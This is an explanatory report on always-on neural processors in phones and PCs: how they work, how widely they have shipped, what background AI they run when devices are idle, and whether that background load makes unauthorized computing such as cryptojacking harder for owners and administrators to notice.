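# Always-on neural processors in phones and PCs, and whether they make unauthorized computing harder to notice

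## What is a neural processor, and what does always-on mean?

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a block of circuitry that does the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind speech recognition, photo search and chatbots. In a phone or PC, it usually sits on the same chip as the main processor. Phones had NPUs before PCs did. Operating systems now use NPUs for inference, which means running a trained model to get an output. Some of this is background inference, which the device performs without the user asking for it at that moment.

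Background inference matters to computer security because an idle machine that runs hot or drains its battery is a classic sign that somebody else is using it. Whether that sign is still reliable depends on how much work devices now do on their own, which depends on what the hardware can do and how much power it uses.

### Many small multiplications

A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. Running the network means multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products, billions of times. A central processor (CPU) can do this, but its few powerful cores are better suited to varied work with many decisions. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, and each can still branch and fetch data independently. A neural processor (NPU) lacks most of that flexibility. *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference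 on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) describes a typical design as an array of multiply-accumulate units, each of which computes a product and adds it to a running total. Fast memory sits beside the array because fetching data from outside the chip would otherwise use much of the energy.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) describes the same trade-off from the programmer's side. A single NPU thread issues one instruction for a whole block of a matrix, so the chip uses little circuitry for control. On Qualcomm's Hexagon, the NPU in Snapdragon phone chips, Hao, Wei and colleagues measured the matrix unit at about 12 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than 300 times the rate of one thread on the general-purpose vector unit next to it.

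NPUs also save computation by using numbers with fewer bits. Developers commonly train models with 32-bit numbers and then quantize them, which means mapping the values to a coarser format, most often 8-bit integers and increasingly 4-bit ones (Baltieri and Peruzzi, 2026, *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0*). A 4-bit integer has only 16 possible values, so a scale factor stored with the weights converts them back to roughly the original range. A model with 7 billion weights takes 28 GB at 32 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits, and only the 4-bit version fits comfortably in a phone.

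The loss of accuracy varies by task. Microsoft's *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM* (2024) gives scores for the small language model built into Windows before and after its weights were reduced to 4 bits. Its score fell from 80.5% to 79.8% on a test of everyday physical reasoning and from 57% to 48% on college computer science questions.

### What a TOPS figure measures

Vendors advertise NPUs by TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. This figure is the number of multiply-accumulates the chip can complete in one clock cycle, times two (a multiplication and an addition count as two operations), times the clock rate. Google lists 256 multiply-accumulates per cycle at 1 GHz for its Coral NPU, a small design for wearables, which makes 512 billion operations per second, or about half a TOPS.

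That calculation doesn't involve running a model, and real workloads fall below the peak it gives for several reasons, including numerical precision. The accelerator maker Hailo rates the same chip at 40 TOPS with 4-bit numbers and 20 with 8-bit numbers. In *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026), one core of AMD's second-generation PC NPU performed about 451 multiply-adds per cycle on 8-bit integers but only 158 on 16-bit numbers, even with matrix blocks sized to nearly fill the core's own memory. Four of Baltieri and Peruzzi's twelve benchmark models would not run on another Hailo chip, which supports a limited set of operations. They conclude that peak throughput is "rarely the binding constraint" in practice.

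The NPU is still faster at raw arithmetic. Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, tested the processors of a 2024 phone, the Xiaomi 15, at 8-bit precision. The NPU reached about 16 TOPS, the GPU 2.5 and the CPU less than 0.4.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It works in two phases that strain different parts of the chip.

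In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the processor can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to hundreds of tokens before fetching the next. Prefill speed is therefore limited by how fast the processor can do arithmetic. In the second phase, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before, so the processor must fetch the weights again for every token, and it does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches. Decode speed is therefore limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data arrives from main memory.

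A rough calculation for the same phone shows how far apart the two limits are. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion operations per token, so 16 TOPS would allow about 1,150 tokens a second. Cai and colleagues measured 1,021 in prefill. In decode, the phone has to read all 3.5 GB of weights for each token, and its memory feeds the CPU at 57–60 GB per second. That limits the CPU to about 17 tokens a second, and the measured speed was 13.2. The NPU managed 13.6, which means it was doing around 0.2 trillion useful operations per second, a little over 1% of its peak.

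*MediaTek NPU and LiteRT* (Wang, Arfaian and Boyer, 2025) reports the same gap on a MediaTek phone chip, where a Google model processes over 1,600 tokens a second in prefill and 28 in decode. Hao and colleagues show that Hexagon's matrix unit works at 16-bit precision on tiles of 32 rows by 32 columns, but a single token in decode fills only one row. The unit still multiplies the other 31 rows, which add nothing to the result. An NPU can therefore be busy for minutes while doing a small fraction of the computing it is rated for, so a "busy" reading is poor evidence of how much work is getting done.

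Studies disagree more than the marketing implies about which processor handles each phase best. Cai and colleagues found the NPU clearly fastest at prefill and the CPU usually fastest at decode. With a smaller model on another phone, the CPU generated 55.7 tokens a second, against 23 for the NPU running Qualcomm's own software. *When NPUs Are Not Always Faster* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. The NPU was 1.27 to 1.62 times slower than a six-core CPU on the main operation of prefill and 1.55 to 1.67 times faster on that of decode, though the decode advantage improved overall speed only a little.

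Software may explain much of the disagreement. Cai and colleagues found that llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running models, left the NPU's matrix unit idle. On the same phone, llama.cpp read prompts at 115 tokens a second and Qualcomm's software read them at 1,464. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) reports that neither processor is consistently faster at decode. Background AI therefore needn't appear as NPU activity at all. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft first designed Phi Silica to read the prompt on the NPU and write the answer on the CPU.

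### Three meanings of always-on

People use "always-on" for three arrangements whose power needs differ by a factor of about a thousand.

The oldest kind of always-on processor is a tiny circuit that processes a sensor signal continuously. With the "Hey Siri" feature enabled, an iPhone passes the microphone signal, about a fifth of a second at a time, to a small neural network that checks for the wake phrase. According to Apple's *Hey Siri*, this runs on a low-power auxiliary processor so that the main processor doesn't have to run all day. Google Research's *Coral NPU* presents the design of that name as a platform for always-on sensing. Google's target for its power use is about 6 milliwatts, which has not been measured on a finished product. If the target is met, a full day of operation would use 0.14 watt-hours, under 1% of a typical phone battery of about 19 watt-hours.

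In the second arrangement, the main NPU runs in bursts. The device runs a model for several seconds and then goes idle again, as when a phone labels the day's photographs overnight. In 2024, VentureBeat reported Microsoft's figure of about 1.5 watts for Phi Silica reading a prompt. Microsoft later put the energy for that step at 4.8 milliwatt-hours, without giving the length of the prompt. A hundred such bursts a day would use 0.48 watt-hours, an average of 20 milliwatts. The daily total depends far more on the duty cycle, the share of time the processor is active, than on the power of any one burst.

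The third is a model that runs without pause, or an agent (a program in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps). Microsoft wrote in 2024 that NPUs could sustain language models "in a semi-continuous loop" and run reasoning agents as background services of the operating system. Qualcomm's *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* (2026) describes the company's newest phone NPU as designed for "always-running AI" but gives no power figure. Both companies were describing what their hardware makes possible, and their statements are not evidence that devices on sale do it by default.

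Power figures for this third arrangement have to come from another source. Cai and colleagues estimated the time and energy a phone would need to work through large sets of test questions on its NPU. For a set of mathematics problems, dividing the energy by the time gives about 7.3 watts for the whole chip on default settings and 2.9 watts after careful tuning. Running around the clock, the chip would use 175 or 70 watt-hours a day, enough to empty a phone battery about nine times or nearly four times. The claim that modern phones are "always running AI" can easily be true if it refers to the wake-word circuit, but a language model that never stops is hard to reconcile with a phone that spends the day in a pocket.

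### From phones to PCs to agents

The first phone chips with a dedicated neural processor, Huawei's Kirin 970 and Apple's A11 Bionic, came out within weeks of each other in 2017. Apple rated its "Neural Engine" at 0.6 trillion operations per second (TOPS). Its best-known use was recognizing the owner's face to unlock the phone.

PCs adopted the idea later, as Microsoft's *How the NPU is paving the way toward a more intelligent Windows* acknowledges. In May 2024 Microsoft introduced the Copilot+ PC, a label for Windows machines with an NPU capable of at least 40 TOPS. Chipmakers soon exceeded that minimum. Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite offered 45 TOPS, AMD went from 16 to 50 within a generation or so, and Intel's Lunar Lake chips reached 48, three times as many as their predecessor. Huculak (2026) reports in *Windows 11 is entering a new era of local AI processing* that by September 2026 Microsoft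 was dropping the Copilot+ name from its new Surface computers while keeping the hardware requirement.

The newest designs are for AI agents. Constellation Research's *Qualcomm outlines cloud to edge vision for AI* lists 80 TOPS for the Snapdragon X2 chips that went into PCs in 2026. For phones, Qualcomm now emphasizes memory as much as arithmetic. Its 2026 NPU has 50% more shared on-chip memory and supports mixture-of-experts models, which might hold 30 billion weights but use only about 3 billion for each token. Both changes reduce the data the NPU must read from main memory per token. This eases the bottleneck in decode, which a higher TOPS rating would do little to relieve.

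Microsoft has also extended Phi Silica, its local language model, to PCs without a qualifying NPU, where it runs on the GPU. The company warns in its documentation that this uses more power, competes with games and video for the GPU, and may overheat machines not built for sustained GPU work.

### The question

Unauthorized use is computing done on a device without the permission of its owner or administrator. The best-known case is cryptojacking, the mining of cryptocurrency on someone else's machine. Unauthorized use adds a hidden load to the baseline, the device's ordinary background computing. Nearly any sustained load stood out when idle devices did almost nothing, but it may not if idle devices are normally busy.

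How much a background load hides depends on how steady it is and where the unauthorized program runs, not just on its size. A high but steady load hides little from someone who knows its usual level, while one that comes and goes unpredictably may hide a good deal. A busy NPU doesn't make a miner on the CPU any harder to find in a list of CPU activity, although the battery reading combines the two loads.

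A device's owner notices unauthorized computing through heat, fan noise, sluggishness and a battery that runs down early. The design of NPUs weakens these clues. Microsoft lists low power use, managed heat and little effect on other tasks as the NPU's advantages over GPUs, and these would presumably benefit an intruder's model as much as the owner's.

The operating system is better placed, because it starts the programs and can record what each one uses. Matching measured computing to the program that caused it is called attribution, and it came late to NPUs. According to Windows Central's *Windows 11 Task Manager is finally getting deeper insights into NPU usage*, Task Manager used to show a single percentage for the whole NPU, and a 2026 preview version added columns for individual processes. A user of the older version who saw the NPU half occupied at midnight could not tell from that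 screen whether Windows or an unauthorized program was using it.

Someone outside the device, such as a network administrator or an electricity supplier, can see only the total data sent or power drawn. A phone running a model at full load draws a few watts, much less than a household refrigerator with its compressor running. An observer at the electricity meter would have had trouble detecting that even when idle phones did nothing, so constant background activity may reduce an outsider's ability to notice unauthorized computing less than it reduces the owner's.

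## How many phones and PCs have one?

Every new iPhone has an NPU, and so do between a third and three-fifths of the PCs shipped in 2026. The share is probably lower among PCs in use, about a fifth, because most owners keep a computer for years. The PC figures are estimates. The firms that track the market disagree about what to count, and they have revised their forecasts several times since 2024.

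### Gartner's shrinking forecasts

The market research firm Gartner (2024) calls any PC with a built-in NPU, including Macs, an "AI PC". In September 2024 it put shipments at 21.5 million for 2023 and forecast 43 million for 2024 and 114 million for 2025, or 43% of all PCs in 2025. By August 2025 Gartner (2025) had lowered its 2024 figure to 38.1 million. It had also cut its 2025 forecast to 77.8 million, or 31%, because tariffs and uncertainty had led buyers to delay purchases. For 2026 it forecast 143 million, or 55%.

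Six months after that forecast, in February 2026, Gartner (2026) announced that higher prices would delay AI PCs' rise to half the market until 2028.

Full-year counts for 2026 won't exist until early 2027, so this estimate is rough. In January, Gartner (2026) counted 270 million PCs of all kinds shipped in 2025. IDC, another research firm, expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). That drop would reduce Gartner's total to about 233 million. If fewer than half of those PCs have an NPU, AI PC shipments will be below 117 million, at least 26 million short of the August 2025 forecast.

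HP's results suggest a higher figure. Alspach (2026), in *HP’s AI PC, Memory, New CEO Updates*, reports that AI PCs made up nearly 60% of HP's shipments in the quarter that ended on October 31, against a target of 50%. The same share worldwide would mean 140 million AI PCs, almost exactly the number in Gartner's abandoned forecast. But HP's share is probably higher than the market's. Xinhua's *HP quarterly revenue rises 9.3 pct, profit falls* (2026) shows HP's commercial revenue growing 23% while its consumer revenue shrank, and businesses buy AI PCs more readily than consumers do. The quarter was also the last of HP's financial year, so if the share rose all year, it ended above the year's average. Gartner's original 2026 forecast will probably be too high, though perhaps by less than its revision implies.

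The number of AI PCs HP ships has probably grown, but much more slowly than the rise in their share of its shipments from 25% to 60% suggests, because the company's total PC shipments fell 29% from the year before. For every 100 PCs HP shipped then, it now ships 71, of which about 42 are AI PCs. The earlier share, just over 25%, is Counterpoint Research's figure for the quarter to July 2025.

### Why the counts disagree

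Macs inflate the early figures. Apple shipped 22.5 million computers in 2024 by Gartner's count, all with an NPU, so Macs made up well over half of that year's 38.1 million "AI PCs". Without Macs, the total was about 16 million in 2024, and shipments of these other machines, the Windows PCs that set off the marketing campaign, were forecast to more than triple to 53 million in 2025.

Other firms count AI PCs differently. IDC (2024) sorted them by NPU speed, with a "next-generation" class for 40 to 60 TOPS and an "advanced" class above 60. No chipmaker had yet announced a product for the advanced class, but the 80-TOPS Snapdragon X2 now qualifies. Counterpoint also uses classes, but it counts GPU speed as well as NPU speed, so a gaming laptop can score highly. TBR's *Supply Chain Threatens the Rise of AI PC in 2026* measures revenue instead of units and leaves out Apple. CONTEXT's *AI PC momentum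 builds* covers laptops sold through European distributors.

TrendForce (2026) put AI laptops at 19.3% of all laptops in 2025, while Gartner had forecast 35.7%. The gap is so wide that TrendForce almost certainly used a stricter definition. Copilot+ PCs, which have at least 40 TOPS, are at the strict end. Engadget's *Microsoft's Copilot+ AI PC plan fizzled, but it still served a purpose* cites IDC data on them from early 2025.

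| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | "AI-advanced" PCs, by NPU or GPU speed | 39% | 59% |
| CONTEXT | Laptops with any NPU, European distributors | 39–40% | none |
| Gartner | PCs with any NPU, Macs included | 31% | 55%, since abandoned |
| TBR | Share of PC revenue, without Apple | 23.9% | 37.9% |
| TrendForce | AI laptops, as a share of laptops | 19.3% | 37.5% |
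| Engadget, citing IDC | Copilot+ PCs, first quarter only | 1.9% | none |

The bottom row is small but matters for background AI, because Microsoft built the language model in Windows for Copilot+ PCs. CONTEXT found that these were only 15% of the NPU laptops sold in Europe, or about 6% of all laptops. Most Windows "AI PCs" from 2025 and earlier have an NPU that can blur a video background but does not meet Microsoft's requirement for running that model.

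### Phones

Phone shipment totals aren't broken down by processor, but they allow rough limits on the share of phones with an NPU. Apple has put an NPU in each new generation of iPhone chip since 2017. IDC forecasts reported by Gangwar imply that about 254 million of the roughly 1.09 billion phones shipped in 2026 will be iPhones, so at least 23% of new phones have an NPU. The true share must be a good deal higher, since many Android phones use Qualcomm or MediaTek chips that include one.

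Far fewer phones can run a generative model, and those that can't often lack the memory. A language model with 3 billion weights takes up 1.5 GB even at 4 bits per weight, and it shares the phone's memory with the operating system and open apps. A phone with 4 GB in total can hardly spare that much.

Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced under $200 in 2025, about 42% of all phones shipped. If none of those could run a generative model, at most 58% of new phones could. The real share was probably much lower, because many phones above $200 also have too little memory.

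IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall to 180 million in 2027. Shipments of phones above $200 would then be slightly higher than in 2025, at about 773 million compared with 734 million, even though total shipments would fall by 314 million. Some of that increase is only inflation, because a $180 phone that now sells for $220 moves into the higher price group without getting a better chip. But most of the lost phones could never have run a language model, so the fall in total shipments overstates the loss of capable devices.

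### From shipments to devices in use

Gartner counts a PC as shipped when the manufacturer sells it into the distribution channel, which can be before anyone has the device in hand. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) links the 20.1% fall in PC shipments in the third quarter of 2026 partly to stock that vendors and sellers had built up ahead of price rises. Some of the PCs counted as shipped in the spring were presumably still in warehouses.

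The larger difference comes from how long people keep their machines. Suppose no existing PC has an NPU, 55% of new PCs have one from now on, the total number of PCs stays the same, and every PC lasts exactly five years. Owners then replace a fifth of all PCs each year, so the share with an NPU rises by 0.55 × 1/5, or 11 percentage points a year. It reaches 22% after two years and 50% after about four and a half. After five years, every PC has been replaced, and the share stays at 55%, the same as among new PCs.

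In practice, some PCs are replaced before five years and others after. If each PC has a one-in-five chance of replacement every year, whatever its age, the average life is still five years, but some old machines stay in use longer. The share after *t* years is then 55% × (1 − 0.8^*t*). It reaches 20% after two years and 37% after five, and passes 50% only after almost eleven. Actual replacement probably falls between these two patterns.

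Owners are also keeping PCs for longer. In February, Gartner expected that by the end of 2026 businesses would keep their PCs 15% longer and consumers 20% longer. In the first version of the example, if PCs last six years instead of five, the yearly gain falls to about 9 percentage points and the halfway mark comes nearly a year later.

The same reasoning gives an estimate for today. Gartner's figures for 2023, 2024 and 2025 add up to about 137 million AI PCs, although the 2025 figure was a forecast. If between a third and three-fifths of the 233 million PCs for 2026 are AI PCs, they add another 78 to 140 million. Five years of sales at roughly 250 million a year would put about 1.25 billion PCs in use, so 17–22% of them would have an NPU. Macs from 2022 add about two percentage points. So even if HP's share held worldwide, at least three-quarters of PCs would have no NPU at the end of 2026.

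### The memory shortage

Data centers for AI are competing with phones and PCs for memory chips. Gangwar reports IDC's estimate that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available capacity. IDC forecasts that phone shipments will fall 14% in 2026 and another 12.6% in 2027. It expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% to 255 million in 2026, then 11.2% to 227 million in 2027. IDC's PC totals are higher than Gartner's. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

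The forecasts changed a good deal during the year. In February Gartner expected shipments to fall by 10.4% for PCs and 8.4% for phones. In August IDC forecast a 16.7% fall for phones (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*), which it has since reduced to 14%. The third-quarter falls were steeper than those forecast for the full year. Phone shipments fell 22% (IDC, 2026, *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026*). Kang (2026), in *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*, reported a 21% fall for PCs, close to IDC's figure, and expected a 27% drop in the fourth quarter.

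The shortage affects AI PCs in particular because they need more memory than the cheapest machines. A Copilot+ PC must have at least 16 GB. At HP, memory and storage rose from 15–18% of the cost of a PC's parts to nearly 40% within a financial year. Even before this increase, TBR found that many business buyers were unwilling to pay 10–20% extra for an AI PC with little immediate use.

The shortage can slow the spread of NPUs and still raise their share of PC sales. Gartner expects PCs under $500 to disappear by 2028, and those are the machines least likely to have a fast NPU. Without them, AI PCs would make up a larger share of sales even if nobody bought an additional one.

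None of these figures measures NPU use. In January, Gartner observed that many organizations were buying AI PCs mainly to future-proof their fleets, because local AI had not yet brought large productivity gains over cloud services. In November, however, HP's executives said customers wanted to run AI locally to save on cloud fees, protect data and get faster responses. HP sells the machines, so its account deserves some caution, but demand may well have changed in those ten months. An NPU adds nothing to a device's baseline until software uses it.

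### Local AI without an NPU

Microsoft dropped the Copilot+ name but kept the NPU requirement, as Huculak notes. Some newer Windows AI features, however, need no local AI hardware. According to Engadget, the "Hey Copilot" voice commands and Copilot Vision, which gives the assistant access to what is on the screen, rely on the cloud.

In June 2026 Microsoft also let developers run the built-in language model on Nvidia graphics cards. The card must be an RTX 30-series or newer with at least 6 GB of video memory, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft is now letting Nvidia GPUs run local AI features* (2026). Windows downloads the model when an app first needs it, and apps can then use it to summarize or rewrite text. The option is still experimental and requires a test build of Windows with Developer Mode switched on, according to Morales (2026) in *Microsoft is reportedly testing Copilot+ AI features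 with discrete GPUs*, so few ordinary users will have it yet.

Nvidia launched the RTX 30 series in 2020, so a gaming PC older than the first "AI PC" could soon do the same background work as a new Copilot+ laptop. Gartner's definition excludes that gaming PC. Nvidia is also entering the laptop market with its own processors, the N1 and N1X, and TrendForce expects them to shift attention from NPU demonstrations to AI agents that run on the device.

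The number of NPUs is a poor guide to how much AI a population of devices runs. It includes new laptops whose AI tasks run in the cloud while the NPU sits idle, and it misses older desktops that can run AI on a graphics card. To notice unauthorized use, an administrator needs to know how much AI normally runs on the devices themselves, whether on the NPU, GPU or CPU. One who watches only the NPU would miss a language model running all night on a gaming PC's graphics card.

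## What does it run when nobody is using the device?

An idle phone or PC mostly indexes its owner's files and photos so that a later search can find them by their contents. Indexing can take hours or days on a new device or after a system update or large import, but afterwards it usually runs in short bursts. Other models run only when an event such as a notification or phone call triggers them.

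The evidence comes from manufacturers' documentation, a few laboratory measurements and complaints from individual owners. None of it gives average NPU use across many real devices, so it is a better guide to when the NPU runs than to how much work it does.

### Why heavy work waits for an idle device

In *Inference in the Shadows*, Xin, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with 8 billion weights on the NPU of a OnePlus 13 phone. While it ran, they tested 25 popular apps one at a time, with about 30 seconds of continuous swiping in each. The share of screen frames that stuttered rose by 153%, while the model slowed by less than 2%.

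The CPU and GPU were waiting for data, not overloaded. They share the phone's main memory with the NPU, and the NPU's requests go first. Chipmakers set that priority for jobs like video recording, where a late frame is lost, and a language model running in the background gets the same priority.

A company that wants its phones to feel quick has good reason to delay long jobs until the phone is locked and charging. Apple does this explicitly for some photo analysis, and Microsoft advises owners to plug in their PCs before the longest indexing run. As a result, a device nobody is using can be doing more computing than one in light use.

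### Search indexing on Windows

Windows has long kept an index of the words in a user's files. Copilot+ PCs add semantic indexing, in which a model converts each document or image into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Items with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a search for "pasta" can also find a lasagna recipe.

Microsoft began testing improved Windows Search on Snapdragon machines in January 2025 (*Previewing improved Windows Search on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders*, 2025) and released it generally on April 25. *Copilot+ PCs are the most performant Windows PCs ever built* (2025), which Microsoft published with the release, credits the NPU with making the search possible on the device.

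Semantic indexing is on by default. According to Microsoft's *Search indexing in Windows*, the first indexing run can take up to a couple of hours, and after that Windows processes only files that have changed. The amount of work depends heavily on settings and habits, so two identical laptops can have quite different baselines of background activity. "Classic" mode covers the desktop and the documents, pictures and music folders, while "Enhanced" covers the whole PC.

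The same help page describes a Windows PC as "constantly tracking changes to files". The tracking is constant but takes very little computing. After the first run, the model is needed only when a file changes, so it should have little to process on a PC that nobody is using, apart from whatever arrives through file syncing.

### Recall

Recall, the Windows feature that saves searchable pictures of the screen, looks like the best candidate for constant background AI. An early version of Microsoft's *Manage Recall* described it as taking a snapshot every five seconds if the screen had changed since the previous one. At that rate, eight hours of steadily changing content would produce 5,760 snapshots. The later version describes the snapshots only as periodic.

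Windows analyzes each snapshot on the PC. It extracts the text and, by default, checks for passwords, card numbers and other sensitive details. Microsoft specifies the NPU for the sensitive-details check. If, for illustration, the NPU needed half a second per snapshot and Windows took one every five seconds, the NPU would be busy with this work 10% of the time.

Recall adds to the baseline only when the screen is changing and the user has turned the feature on. It is therefore inactive when the user walks away, unless a video or something similar keeps playing. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* explains that each user of a PC has to opt in separately, and that on PCs that an organization manages, Windows removes the feature unless an administrator allows it. An office administrator who finds a busy NPU at midnight can therefore usually rule out Recall.

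*Microsoft's Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026) describes an app Microsoft is also testing, which stores only what the user chooses to save and doesn't record the screen automatically. On the Mac, ChatGPT users can turn on a feature similar to Recall called Computer History, according to Windows Central's *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*. How much such a feature adds to the computer's baseline activity depends on whether the analysis happens on the computer or on a company's servers.

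### Photographs on Apple devices

Apple's Photos app groups pictures by the people in them. One neural network finds the faces and upper bodies in each picture, and two more convert them into lists of numbers. A clustering algorithm then groups similar lists. Apple says the clustering runs "typically overnight during device charging". The face network runs on the Neural Engine, Apple's NPU, and in the iOS 15 version it took less than 4 milliseconds per face.

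A separate model recognizes what a picture shows, such as a beach or a birthday. It took just under 9.7 milliseconds per picture on an iPhone 13, by Apple's figures for iOS 16. At these speeds, a library of 20,000 pictures with three faces each would take about seven minutes of Neural Engine time, a little over three for the scenes and four for the faces.

Finding the pets in a photo library can take up to a few days, according to Apple's *If you can’t find pets in the People & Pets album*. An iPhone or iPad does this only while it is locked and connected to power, but a Mac can do it whenever the Photos app is not in use.

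Waiting probably explains part of the gap between minutes and days, since a phone that charges for an hour a day needs several days to finish a job of several hours. The seven-minute figure also excludes reading and decoding the files, analyzing videos, and running any larger models Apple has added since. Much of that work doesn't use the Neural Engine, so photo analysis can take several days without keeping the NPU active throughout.

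On Macs, the CPU does much of the background work. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which tasks require mains power?* (2026) examined the settings files in macOS 26.5 and concluded that photo analysis probably waits for mains power. The analysis can then heavily load the CPU's efficiency cores, the slower ones meant for background tasks, particularly when the owner has added or edited many images since the laptop was last plugged in. It can also trigger more search indexing.

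Apple's malware scanner also waits for mains power before running its daily and weekly scans, and a scan can occupy an entire efficiency core for well over half an hour. Anyone who tries to spot malware by its load on an idle Mac has to allow for the load from these scans.

### The 2026 reindexing

In 2026 Apple changed the structure of the index behind Spotlight, its device-wide search, which also supplies information to the new version of Siri. An iPhone updated to the first test version of iOS 27 had to reindex all its contents. MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why Spotlight Indexing Can Take Days After an Update* (2026) reports that Apple published guidance on indexing delays in August.

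9to5Mac's *Apple says these three things can speed up the new Spotlight indexing* reports that the first indexing pass can take hours or even days, and that later updates are much faster. Indexing is faster when the device is idle, charging and online. Each device builds its own index, so someone with an iPhone, an iPad and a Mac has to wait for three long first passes.

In *Anyone Else Stuck on "Indexing in Progress" for a Week*, the owner of an iPhone 11 Pro reported that indexing had not finished after about seven days, despite nights on the charger, and suspected a bug. The phone was old and running test software, so most people probably waited less with the finished version.

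Apple had also started some of the work early, with the iOS 26.6 update, so an administrator who expected the extra load only in the days after the move to iOS 27 would have missed part of it.

Apple tells owners that it is normal for an update to temporarily affect battery life and temperature, because the device is still finishing its setup in the background. An owner who follows this advice will therefore spend the first days after an update disregarding two of the usual signs of unauthorized use.

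### Summaries, calls and training on phones

Language models on phones usually run in much shorter bursts. Xin and colleagues list notification summaries and suggested replies on Apple devices, call translation on Samsung phones, and search of on-screen content with Google's Gemini Nano. They describe many of these features as sporadic because a message or request has to trigger them.

The bursts are short. At the speeds Cai and colleagues measured on a Xiaomi phone, the NPU would process a 500-token message in about half a second and generate a 30-token summary in a little over two seconds, using a model with 7 billion weights. A hundred such summaries a day would take about four and a half minutes, a duty cycle of 0.3%. A smaller model would normally need less time.

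Call features such as scam detection and translation run for longer, but only during a call, so they don't run when nobody is using the phone. Google's Scam Detection, which checks a conversation for signs of fraud, was off by default when it launched on Pixel phones in 2024.

On-device training usually happens at night. Google's Gboard keyboard uses federated learning, in which each phone trains a small model on what its owner types and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. Google designed this training to run when a phone is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi. The same conditions suit photo analysis and search indexing, so several kinds of background work have to share the same few hours.

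### Loads that owners could not explain

In *NPU almost always active after bootup. Copilot+ pc with Qualcom processor*, a request for help posted on a Microsoft forum on April 20, 2025, Stubkjaer (2025) reported that the NPU in their Copilot+ PC, which had a Qualcomm chip, kept switching between 0 and 80% use. It spent equal time at each level, averaging 40%, while no application was open and the CPU was at 1%. Task Manager did not yet break NPU use down by program, so it did not help find the cause.

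Nearly seven months later, a second user replied that they had seen a Snapdragon NPU running close to 100% most of the time and had traced it to file indexing. The user's test, which any owner can repeat, was to pause indexing in Settings and see whether the NPU load dropped. Indexing that laptop took "a couple of months" after the user copied over 50 GB of files from an older machine, while Microsoft estimates a couple of hours for a first run.

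Nobody confirmed that indexing was also the cause in the first case, and Microsoft didn't release semantic indexing to the public until five days after that user's post. The PC could have been running a test version of Windows, which had included the feature since January, or something else may have been using the NPU.

*Mac beachballs or lagging performance?* (Lovejoy, 2026) describes a Mac that had become slow under macOS 26.5. Activity Monitor showed a process called mediaanalysisd using between 50% and 150% CPU, where 100% means one fully occupied core. Other owners reported the same thing, and their consensus was that macOS was analyzing their photo libraries. The only remedy Lovejoy found was to leave the Mac plugged in overnight so the analysis could finish.

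The problem did not affect every Mac. In June, MacTrast's *Are you seeing beachballs or slow performance on your Mac* (2026) reported no unusual activity on the writer's own M4 Mac mini, though that machine might already have finished the job or not yet started it. *Fixing mediaanalysisd Storage and CPU Use* collects earlier complaints, from the previous version of macOS, including one about a laptop that was hot to the touch after the process had kept a core busy for more than a week.

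The owner of a MacBook Air complained that it seemed to use more power asleep than awake (risa2000, 2025, *M3 MacBook Air 15" power consumption in sleep higher than when awake*). In the owner's list of what ran during 24 hours of supposed sleep, the process mediaanalysisd had used 10 hours and 15 minutes, a helper process 3 hours, and the search indexer 8 hours and 20 minutes. If these are hours of CPU time, they are equivalent to one core running for about 90% of the 24 hours.

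The owner wrote that the laptop "may as well be mining crypto". They had noticed the extra load, measured it and found the process names, but still could not tell whether the work was legitimate. A process name alone does not show that, because malware can use the name of a system process.

These user reports show that background AI can run for days or months on some machines. We can't tell from them how often that happens, because people whose computers behave normally rarely post about it.

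### Is the baseline constant?

Some activity never stops, though its level varies. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) examined 13 days of system logs from a Mac mini that its owner leaves awake at night, with every app closed, to make hourly backups. The rate of log entries did not drop overnight. But a log entry records only that something happened, and a brief routine check can produce as many entries as a long calculation. Most of the logged activity may have had nothing to do with AI.

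The AI work follows a recognizable pattern. It starts with a long run after device setup, an update or an import, during which the processor may be busy whenever conditions allow. After that, it runs in short bursts as files change and messages arrive, and for longer on some nights after a day of taking photographs. The next major update can start the cycle again.

An average doesn't show how the load changes over time. Suppose an NPU is fully busy for the first 60 days of a year and then busy 1% of the time. Its average for the year is about 17%, but its load isn't close to that on any day. Someone who took 17% as normal would suspect an intruder every day for the first two months and later overlook a hidden load of 10%.

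The timing also differs between devices. An update starts indexing on many phones in the same week, so an administrator can compare one phone with the rest. Importing photos or setting up a new laptop starts it on only one machine, which then stands out for an innocent reason. The administrator therefore needs to know when each device last had such an event. An owner at home often knows already, having just bought the laptop or installed the update.

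AI software can also be loaded into memory without computing anything. Arneson (2026), in *WorkloadsSessionHost using 4GB RAM on Copilot+ PC*, reported that Windows' AI components took up 3–4 GB of memory at startup on a PC whose owner used none of the AI features. Disabling the related service did not keep it from starting. A Microsoft moderator said that Windows treats these components as a core part of the system, but called that much memory use alarming and possibly a fault. The report gives no sign that the NPU was doing anything. Someone who checked only the running processes would conclude that this PC was always running AI.

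### Agents left running overnight

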